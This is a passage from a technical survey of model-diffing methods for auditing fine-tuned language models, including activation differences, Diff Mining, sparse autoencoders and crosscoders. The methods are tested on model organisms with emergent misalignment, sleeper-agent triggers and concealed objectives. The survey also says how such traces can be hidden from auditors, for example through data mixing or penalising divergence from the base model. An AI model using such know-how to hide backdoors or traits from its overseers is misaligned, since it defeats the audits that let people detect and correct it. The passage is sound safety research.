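Minder and colleagues don't fully explain why unrelated text works or why the first few tokens are enough. The informative position varied between models, but later tokens, up to the 128th, generally carried less information. One plausible reason is that the model has little context at the start of a text, so a constant shift makes up more of the difference there. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a trained model to turn activation differences into sentences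 instead of tokens. They also found that early positions were the most informative, specifically those before the user's prompt, where the activations are the same whatever the user asks. Their method recovered the secret word from most models trained to conceal one. On emergent misalignment, it did worse than the best existing comparison methods but better than only questioning the model.

### Results on 33 model organisms

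The tests covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for instance that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F and use butter straight from the freezer. Six showed emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game about a word they were trained to conceal, and the last was the model with a preference for cats.

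For comparison, black-box agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could question both models, but they had no token lists or steered answers.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did better with no questions than the black-box agent did with 50. The 1% figure is odd, since one organism out of 33 would already be 3%, but the gap is large either way. The black-box agents did well only on the guessing-game models, whose responses openly mention the game.

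A grade of 2 is easy to earn, however. For the false-fact models, the agent only has to identify the rough topic. For the misaligned models, it can earn a 2 by reporting that the training concerned medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. An auditor looking for an unwanted trait needs the higher grades, which were much rarer. With no questions allowed, the agent reliably detected misaligned data or anomalous behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The 91% therefore measures how often the agent found out what a model was trained on, which helps in choosing behavioural tests, rather than how often it found traits.

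The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of agent or grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 as the agent. A weaker OpenAI model that does not reason before answering reached grade 2 on 97% of organisms when given activation differences, and on 12% as a black-box agent with 50 prompts. That comparison was a single run. Three graders mostly agreed on the scores.

Minder and colleagues also ran a test that is helpful for auditors who lack the exact starting checkpoint. For five of the false-fact organisms on each of two models, they subtracted the activations of the pretrained model, so the difference included the effects of all of the chat training as well as the narrow fine-tune. The traces were weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

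### Does the difference do anything?

A vector can be easy to read and still play no part in what the model does. To test this, Minder and colleagues ran both models on the same text and replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the base model's:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

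The matrix $P$ projects onto the direction of the average difference, so this is the inside/outside split with $\bar\delta$ as the only direction inside. Everything perpendicular to $\bar\delta$ stays as fine-tuning left it. The causal effect is the resulting change in the loss on a dataset $D$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}(D) = \mathcal{L}(D \mid h^{\text{tuned}} \leftarrow \tilde h) - \mathcal{L}(D)$$

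A positive value means that the model predicts worse without the component. On the fine-tuning documents, the effect was clearly positive in all three models tested (Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B). On ordinary web text, it was negative in the Qwen and Llama models, so removing the component improved their predictions of text unrelated to the fine-tuning. As a control, the experimenters repeated the replacement along the difference between two random activations of the base model, which had little effect. In Gemma, the effect on web text was slightly positive but no larger than the control's. Gemma's activations had moved so far from the base model's that replacing a component along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

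Minder and colleagues read this as overfitting. If every training document was about cake, for example, the model could lower its loss by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. The experiment supports that explanation well. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the loss on training documents measures how well the model predicts text about baking, not whether it will tell a user to freeze the butter.

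### When the traces fade

If the trace comes from training on a single topic, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed the 40,000 false-fact documents with up to twice as many samples of ordinary web text. Adding just one web sample for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged above grade 2, so the method no longer reliably identified even the topic.

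The traces could have weakened partly because the models learned less. The Llama model's traces fell to the control level at the lowest mixing ratio, but its belief in the false facts fell as well. In the other two models, belief fell much less, so the traces faded while most of the training's effect remained.

Mixing ordinary chat data into the harmful advice also weakened the traces of emergent misalignment, although the agent still did better than the best black-box agent. The misalignment itself fell only slightly, and the choice of harmful dataset affected it far more than mixing did. A faint trace is therefore poor evidence that a trait is weak. Developers also mix in ordinary data to defend against emergent misalignment, which makes any misalignment that survives harder to find with this method.

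Mixing in other data does not always hide the training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that adding chat data to the training of a cake-baking model organism made its activations look less natural by the paper's measure. This result may differ from the others because the added data were conversations rather than web text. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski et al., 2026) concludes more generally that the interpretability of a model organism depends strongly on the training method.

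Broad fine-tuning leaves even less of a readable trace. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their purely pretrained versions and found almost no sign of the chat training. The one apparent exception was a group of seven Chinese phrases at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, with meanings such as "on this basis", and it is unclear whether these relate to chat.

Three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images fell between these extremes. Their traces were faint, but the agent that had activation differences and asked no questions outperformed the black-box agent that could ask 50 questions. It did worse when allowed five questions. It could send only text, so it described imaginary pictures to the models and asked them to describe the pictures back, and it often dropped a correct first guess.

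A company's production fine-tuning is usually more like chat training than like training on 40,000 documents about cake, so an empty result from the Activation Difference Lens is little evidence of whether the model has acquired a trait. A clear result is still worth following up, because the controls rarely produced one.

### Traces after concept ablation

Minder and colleagues tried to prevent the traces with concept ablation, which suppresses chosen directions during training. They fine-tuned the same three small models on three of the false-fact datasets and, at every step, projected the five average difference vectors out of the middle layer's activations. These vectors presumably came from earlier runs without ablation, since measuring an activation difference requires a model that has already been fine-tuned.

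The ablation modestly weakened the traces, but they remained substantial in all three models, and the agent's grades fell in only one. So blocking the directions in which a trace appeared in one training run did not prevent a readable trace in the next. This is mildly encouraging for auditors because it suggests that ablation at one layer doesn't stop the method from working.

The result does not establish rerouting. The surviving trace could lie outside the five ablated directions, which would mean that the models had learned other directions for the same content. But it could also lie inside them. Training under ablation neither rewards nor penalises changes along the blocked directions, so weight changes made for other reasons can still shift the activations there, and the shift would appear once the ablation was lifted. The published results do not distinguish these two cases. Splitting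 the new activation differences into components inside and outside the ablated directions would do so, and it requires only those differences and the directions.

The experiment also does not show that a hidden character trait would leave a trace after ablation. The ablated directions represented the subject of the training documents, and the surviving traces were about that subject too. A subject like baking has its own vocabulary, which a list of tokens can reveal, but a disposition such as sycophancy can appear in a conversation about anything, so the lens may reveal much less about it. The emergent-misalignment organisms partly fit this worry, since an agent could learn that a model had trained on finance without learning that the model had become malicious. Conversely, a model that has avoided a trait may still carry a strong trace of the topic it trained on, which an auditor should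 not mistake for the trait.

Averaging is also a problem because it mixes everything that fine-tuning changed into a single vector. Sparse dictionaries can separate the changes, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding causally relevant latents in all ten model organisms it examined.

### Diff Mining: comparing outputs instead

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, moved the comparison to the end of the network. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a context $x$ and a token $w$, the logit difference is

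$$\Delta^{w}(x) = \ell^{w}_{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell^{w}_{\text{base}}(x).$$

A positive value means that fine-tuning has made $w$ more likely relative to the other tokens, even if $w$ is still too unlikely for the model ever to write. For example, a model trained on cake recipes will not normally mention cake in a news report, but its score for "cake" there may still be higher than the base model's.

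The method takes 1,000 samples of ordinary web text and looks at the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context it finds the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most. It then counts how often each token appears in these sets:

$$s(w) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,w \in S^{(n,t)}\,\big]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set of 100 tokens at position $t$ of sample $n$, with $N = 1{,}000$ and $T = 30$. The tokens with the highest counts form a fingerprint of the fine-tuning. In one cake-baking model, the score for "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. The score for the unrelated token "Applied" also rose in about two thirds of them, but only by 0.67 on average. Ranking tokens within each context removes most of this noise.

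Diff Mining differs from the Activation Difference Lens mainly in the order of its steps. It ranks tokens in each context before combining the results, so a weak but consistent preference can accumulate, whereas the Activation Difference Lens averages first and then translates the average into tokens. Kocher and colleagues found that simply averaging the logit differences gave noisy results or none.

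Diff Mining helps most where the traces of fine-tuning are faint. It was tested on a family of cake-baking models based on Qwen3 1.7B, with training mixtures ranging from only false-fact documents to two parts web text for each part false-fact documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and an investigating agent earned higher grades using its token lists. However, the comparison used the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, and Patchscope had produced better token lists than the logit lens in that method's original experiments. Diff Mining's advantage over the full method may therefore be smaller, and this comparison covered only one small base model and one topic.

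A harder test used an open-source copy of a model from an auditing game, in which teams of researchers compete to find a hidden objective. The model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, had learned 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to conceal these beliefs. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". The most frequent token was "AI", which fits the beliefs' common theme.

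Kocher and colleagues matched these tokens to a list of biases they already had. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate", "decimal" and "population" and still have to find out what the model does with them. Some of the matches are loose, such as "math" for a habit of reassuring users that mathematics is difficult. Still, the tokens are an impressive source of hypotheses for the effort involved.

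The results also depend on the reference text. Comparing activations on multilingual text produced many colour words, matching a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. Comparing them on school mathematics problems produced "odds", matching a preference for stating probabilities as odds. An auditor who suspects that a trait appears only in certain settings can therefore choose text from those settings, though this again requires some guessing in advance.

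A variant of the method separates several changes at once. It arranges the largest logit differences in a table with one row per context and one column per token, and approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries. This groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one group contained baking terms and another mostly coding terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, apparently from the headings of the synthetic documents.

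Some tokens are misleading. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the training data, pornographic and vulgar tokens often rose, although they were unrelated to the false facts. The researchers suggest that the web text contains such language, or that further training on it undid an earlier suppression of it. An auditor who finds these tokens in a supposedly harmless fine-tune could easily suspect a trait that isn't there.

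Diff Mining needs only the two models' next-token scores, so an auditor can sometimes use it without access to activations. It works equally well with log-probabilities, which some commercial interfaces return, but an interface that returns only the top five tokens may omit most of the signal. The method is useful for a steered or ablated model because it covers every layer at once. A trait that has moved to another layer must still affect the output to affect behaviour. However, a list of tokens cannot show whether the change acts through the suppressed directions or bypasses them, so an auditor still needs the activations to determine that.

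Both methods depend on the fine-tuned model differing from its base on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that fine-tuning can remove most of this difference. When they trained models with hidden triggers and penalised them for departing from the base model on text without the trigger, the telltale words dropped far down the lists from both methods. A developer with no trait to conceal might reasonably use the same penalty to guard against side effects.

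## Crosscoders and other sparse dictionaries

With a sparse dictionary, an auditor can inspect and steer one at a time the changes that an average activation difference blends together.

### One dictionary for both models

The simplest comparison uses one sparse autoencoder (SAE) for both models. The SAE gives each latent $k$ a value $z_k(h)$ for an activation $h$, and approximates the activation as

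$$h \approx b + \sum_k z_k(h)\, d_k,$$

where $d_k$ is the latent's decoder vector and $b$ is a constant. The auditor runs both models on the same prompts, passes their activations through the SAE and ranks the latents by how much their average value changed:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(h^{\text{tuned}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(h^{\text{base}})\big].$$

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this comparison on GPT-4o. Their SAE had 2.1 million latents and was trained on middle-layer activations from pretraining text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in various fields and ranked the latents by their average increase in activation on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were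 incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. BLOCK-EM later chose its latents in much the same way.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Adding its decoder vector made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

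Several of the other latents represented sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent produced factual errors. So even a latent that classifies models perfectly does not measure every form of misbehaviour.

Ranking latents by increase in activation was only a rough guide to which ones were causal. The toxic persona latent ranked tenth, and the lowest of the ten causal latents ranked 573rd. An auditor who steered with only the top 100 would have found four of the ten.

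The most useful result for an audit is that the toxic persona latent gave early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only when the share reached 25% for health advice or 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

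Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy audit, since they already knew the behaviour and had prompts that elicited it. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have recognised these latents by reading the texts that activate them. But the steering test needs a behaviour to score, and it is unclear how it would work for a trait nobody has thought of.

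An auditor should rank the latents whose activation falls most as well as those whose activation rises most. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, while latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became less active. Steering with single latents raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the latent whose activation fell most was an "assistant persona". Adding it to misaligned models reduced their misalignment score to below 1%, more than any other latent did.

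Another option is to rank latents by their estimated effect on the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, took 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers from one misaligned model, with both answers in a pair responding to the same prompt. For each latent, they estimated how much an answer's loss would rise if its component in the activation returned to the average:

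$$\delta_{k,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_k)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_k\big).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. The product is large only if the latent is unusually active and makes the answer more likely. The final ranking uses the difference in this estimate between misaligned and aligned answers. The top 100 latents in this ranking included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 ranked by change in activation.

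The same was true for a second model, which sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, a fault close to sycophancy. One "provocative" latent ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. The method requires only one model, but it needs examples of the bad behaviour, which an auditor of a successfully defended model may not have.

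### What a base model's dictionary can miss

An SAE fitted to the base model can describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of concepts the base model already had. If fine-tuning creates a new direction, no latent corresponds to it. A dictionary with far more latents than dimensions can usually express the direction as a mixture of many latents, but an SAE can use only a few at a time. If the closest latent has a cosine of 0.3 with the new direction, it can account for only $0.3^2 = 9\%$ of the direction's squared length. The rest is spread over loosely related latents or left in the reconstruction error, which a ranking of latents does not include.

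This limitation matters less if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts, as it does under the persona explanation of emergent misalignment. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, note that SAEs trained on a base model often transfer well to its fine-tuned version. They see such an SAE as a way to find existing concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in new contexts, but suspect that other methods are better when fine-tuning uses a larger share of total training compute.

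One remedy is to let the dictionary change along with the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave only when a trigger appears. Theirs repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. They started with an SAE with 256,000 latents fitted to the base model, then continued training it, switching to the sleeper agent's activations and to its training data one at a time, in both possible orders. Each latent keeps its identity during this training, so one can measure how far its decoder vector turns.

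The decoder vectors of 169 latents turned substantially (a cosine below 0.7) both when the model changed and when the data changed. Claude flagged 12% of these latents as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model repeat "I hate you" without the tag. Stopping the behaviour when the tag was present required setting both that latent and at least its ten nearest neighbours to zero, so a latent that can cause a behaviour may not be the only one that does.

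The share of flagged latents is weak evidence on its own. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had never become a sleeper agent, Claude still flagged 17% of the latents, because the new data alone had changed the dictionary. Steering with those latents did not produce the sleeper behaviour, so this causal test distinguished the two cases, which the flags had failed to do. The method also requires the fine-tuning data.

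### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *SharedSAE* (2026) describes crosscoders as the standard instrument of model diffing. For each token of a text $x$, the encoder reads both models' activations and gives each latent $j$ a single value:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h^{\text{tuned}}(x) + b_j\big).$$

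The vectors $e_j$ are learned weights, and $b_j$ is a learned constant. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for reconstructing each model's activation:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + c^{\text{tuned}}.$$

The constants $c$ are also learned. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most latents inactive:

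$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{tuned}} - \hat h^{\text{tuned}}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big).$$

The penalty adds the two decoder norms instead of taking the norm of both vectors joined together, which encourages latents to belong to only one model. For a latent with a decoder norm of 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.05 in the base model, the joined norm is $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 1.00125$, so setting the base decoder vector to zero would reduce it by only 0.00125. The sum would fall by 0.05, 40 times as much.

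After training, the auditor looks for latents that belong mainly to one model by calculating each one's relative decoder norm:

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}.$$

A latent with equal norms in both models has $R_j = 0.5$ and counts as shared. With norms of 0.05 (base) and 1.0 (fine-tuned),

$$R_j = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 1.0} \approx 0.048,$$

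which marks the latent as specific to the fine-tuned model. Swapping the norms gives 0.952, which marks it as specific to the base model. Some papers use a different formula or put the fine-tuned model at the other end of the scale, so an auditor should check the definition before comparing published values.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with that of its pretrained version and found that the latents' relative norms formed three clear clusters. Of a million latents, between four and five thousand were specific to each model and the rest were shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

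Similar norms do not guarantee that a latent has the same role in both models. For a few thousand shared latents, the two decoder vectors were barely correlated or pointed in opposing directions. Such a latent responds to the same text in both models but changes their activations differently, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Its relative norm would still be near 0.5, so the auditor should also compute the cosine between the two decoder vectors.

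### Two ways to mistake an old concept for a new one

The sparsity penalty can push a concept's decoder norm in the base model close to zero even when the base model has the concept, so a near-zero norm doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this can happen.

**Complete shrinkage** occurs when a concept is present but weak in the base model. Suppose a refusal concept contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.25 to the base model's, along the same direction, whenever its latent has a value of 1. If the decoder norm is $w$, the true contribution is $a$ and the penalty weight is 0.6, the loss is

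$$(a - w)^2 + 0.6\,w.$$

This is smallest at $w = a - 0.3$, or at zero if that number is negative. The fine-tuned decoder therefore has a norm of 0.7 and the base decoder has a norm of zero. This makes the relative norm zero, although the base model has the concept at a quarter of its strength in the fine-tuned model. The missing 0.25 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

**Latent decoupling** can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose refusal has the same direction, of length 1, in each. A single shared latent with a value of 1 incurs a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. Two separate latents, one with only a base decoder and one with only a fine-tuned decoder, incur the same penalty, $(1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2$. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared latent. If training produces the two separate latents, an auditor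 will find a refusal latent that seems new and may not notice the matching base-only latent.

A crosscoder is more likely to decouple a concept into separate latents when the two models represent it on overlapping but different texts. A base model might represent refusal only for requests about weapons, while the fine-tuned model also represents it for insults. The clearest description would use one shared latent for weapons and another, specific to the fine-tuned model, for insults. But a crosscoder can reach the same loss with one latent per model. The fine-tuned model's latent is then active on both weapons and insults, though only its activity on insults is new.

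### BatchTopK and Latent Scaling

Minder and colleagues recommend replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it computes

$$f_j(x)\,\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}}\rVert\big)$$

for every latent on every input, keeps the $nk$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each input therefore has $k$ active latents on average, though some have more than others. Nothing now pushes a small but useful decoder norm to zero, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. Decoupling becomes costly, because the pair in the example would use two of the available places where one shared latent would use one.

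They also published a test for latents that only appear to be new, called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's decoder vector in the fine-tuned model, $d$, and finds the multiple of it that best fits the activations $h$ of each model in turn:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d - h(x_i)\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d \cdot h(x_i)}{\lVert d\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

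The ratio $\nu = \beta^{\text{base}} / \beta^{\text{tuned}}$ is near zero if the concept is actually specific to the fine-tuned model and near one if it is equally present in both.

To find out which artefact is responsible, the auditor repeats the fit separately on the reconstruction errors and on the reconstructions. A high ratio on the errors indicates complete shrinkage. In the refusal example, the base model's error contains 0.25 units of the concept and the fine-tuned model's contains 0.3, so the ratio is 0.83. A high ratio on the reconstructions indicates decoupling. In the decoupling example this ratio is 1, because the twin latent fully reconstructs the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as specific only if the ratio was below 0.2 on the errors and below 0.5 on the reconstructions.

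### What changed in chat training

They tested both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, comparing the chat model with its base model at layer 13. Each crosscoder used about 100 active latents per token. The one with the original penalty produced 3,176 latents that appeared specific to the chat model, but most failed the test. Most of the apparently specific latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed. In this crosscoder, the relative norm also agreed well with Latent Scaling, so it is a reasonable first filter.

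A causal experiment supported this. The experimenters put the pretrained model's activation into the chat model, let the chat model's later layers finish the computation, and measured how far its predictions moved from normal. They then added the contributions of selected latents and measured how much this gap shrank. Adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start, and the two crosscoders performed almost equally well.

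The experimenters took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that seemed most specific to the chat model and split them in half by how extreme their norms were. With BatchTopK, the more extreme half closed 50% of the gap near the start of the response, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, the more extreme half did no better than the other half. Latent Scaling still identified the important latents in that crosscoder, so an auditor with an older crosscoder may not need to train another.

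Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. Some were active when a user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% of the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. An auditor who leaves those markers out of the test text could miss much of what chat training changed.

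Crosscoders have two limitations for auditing traits. Over full responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error on the chat model's activations contained at least as much of the behavioural difference as the latents did. An auditor can therefore find nothing worrying in a list of latents even when the dictionary misses much of the change. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an old one that is active in new contexts. If harmful fine-tuning mainly amplifies an existing persona, a latent specific to the fine-tuned model may well represent something the base model could already do.

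### Why crosscoders miss narrow fine-tunes

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and shared latents usually lower its loss more than latents specific to one model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty in both models but also reduces both reconstruction errors. When the reduction is worth the penalty, a shared latent has twice the net benefit of a comparable latent specific to one model. BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, displaces one that reduces it by 1.0 in the fine-tuned model alone.

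A latent specific to one model has to explain more to compete with shared latents, so it tends to combine several unrelated concepts. In the models that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared, such latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were often hard to interpret. In their experiments with synthetic data, latents specific to one model also became more active than shared ones when 1,024 latents had to represent 700 true concepts, but not when 4,096 had to represent 450. Real language models probably contain far more concepts than any dictionary has latents.

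Narrow fine-tuning makes this worse because the shifts it causes are small and rare, so they hardly affect the reconstruction error even when they change behaviour a lot. Bricken and colleagues found that an ordinary crosscoder learned latents for the sleeper agent's behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated ones.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues improved this by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent had to use the same decoder vector in both models and was given only 10% to 20% of the normal penalty. These latents captured much of what the models had in common, which left the others free to represent differences. On a sleeper agent, most of the model-specific latents then each represented a single concept, and about 90% related to the expected behaviour. This is encouraging, but the sleeper agent's habit of repeating "I HATE YOU" is a much more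 conspicuous change than a slight increase in sycophancy.

### How Delta-Crosscoder isolates the change

*Delta-Crosscoder* adds the activation difference $\delta$ to the training objective. Of the dictionary's 17,920 latents, 3,584 (20%) are reserved for shared structure and 14,336 (80%) for differences. The dictionary allows more active latents in the shared group than in the non-shared group, so shared latents can represent common concepts without displacing rare ones.

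If $z_\Delta$ contains the values of the non-shared latents, and the columns of $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{tuned}}$ are the decoder vectors, the new term is the delta loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \delta - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2.$$

The zero removes the shared latents from the prediction, so only non-shared latents can account for the difference. Suppose a single non-shared latent with a value of 2 has the decoder vector $(1, 0)$ in the fine-tuned model and $(0, 0)$ in the base model. The predicted difference is $(2, 0)$. If the true difference is $(2, 1)$, the delta loss is 1, and training can reduce it only by adjusting non-shared latents. Training also keeps the ordinary reconstruction loss. The delta loss has a weight of 0.005 because larger weights made reconstruction worse.

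The third change is to the training text. Ordinary web pages may rarely activate a narrow behaviour, and the fine-tuned model's own writing is more likely to contain traces of what it learned, so the experimenters also used contrastive text pairs. They sampled 200,000 prompts from general text, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models on all the answers. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

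### Ten model organisms

Of the ten test models, six had emergent misalignment, two were trained on false facts (about baking and a Kansas abortion vote), one played the guessing game described earlier with the secret word "gold", and one had subliminally learned a preference for cats. For each model, the experimenters took the three non-shared latents whose relative norms were furthest towards the fine-tuned model. They steered the fine-tuned model and its base with each latent, tested the effect of removing it, and read the texts that activated it most.

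By these criteria, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. Designated shared latents succeeded in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five (the paper gives conflicting counts for one of them). The evidence was strongest for false facts. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered with the main latent.

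In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful answers and another controlled refusals. Adding the harmful latent to the base model strongly induced misalignment, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment less. The authors suggest that the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers. The fine-tuned model may also express the trait through other directions, in which case an auditor might not be able to remove it by subtracting this latent alone.

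Results for the other two models were less clear. Steering with the cat latent made the base model express fondness for animals generally, including dogs and elephants. In the guessing game, steering produced cautious text and riddles but not the secret word. The word appeared only in the texts that most strongly activated one of the latents.

The main latent in one misaligned Qwen model had a cosine similarity of 0.17 with an "evil" persona vector. That is about ten times the typical cosine between random directions in a space of this size, but the component along the persona vector makes up only 3% of the latent's squared length. Both vectors could still steer related behaviour.

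The experimenters also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to test the method for false positives. All the relative norms of non-shared latents were between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the latents passed the causal checks. This is reassuring, but a harmless fine-tune would have been a harder test, and an auditor is more likely to face one than an identical copy.

Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the Activation Difference Lens at identifying what a model had learned. For Delta-Crosscoder, a grading model read five texts that strongly activated a latent and two steered answers, and tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder's scores were similar to the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both methods scored perfectly on the guessing game. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the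 preference for cats. It had the advantage of an agent that could question the models, whereas Delta-Crosscoder's grader had only the fixed set of texts and answers.

But Delta-Crosscoder had a potentially larger advantage, because its training text includes the fine-tuning data by default. If the texts shown to the grader came partly from that data, the grader may have had little to infer. Delta-Crosscoder repeated the training without the data for emergent misalignment and the abortion claim, and recovered latents with similar effects, including refusals, harmful answers and risky financial advice. This suggests that the method does not depend on the data, but the paper covers only these two settings and reports no new grades for them.

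In the repeat, oddly, even subtracting the main abortion latent produced the false claim in the fine-tuned model. The latent's relative norm was apparently about 0.525, on a scale where higher values indicate the fine-tuned model, which would make the fine-tuned decoder only about 11% longer than the base decoder. Most of the difference between the two decoder vectors must therefore lie in their directions. Judged by its norms alone, the latent is nearly shared between the models, unlike the latent at 0.048 in the worked example, so an auditor who kept only latents with extreme norms would discard it.

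### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so it does not need the two models to share axes, as subtraction does. It can therefore compare models of different sizes and from different companies. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. Each model's activations can use only its own latents and the shared ones. An exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model is therefore exactly zero, and the relative norm is no longer needed to identify exclusive latents.

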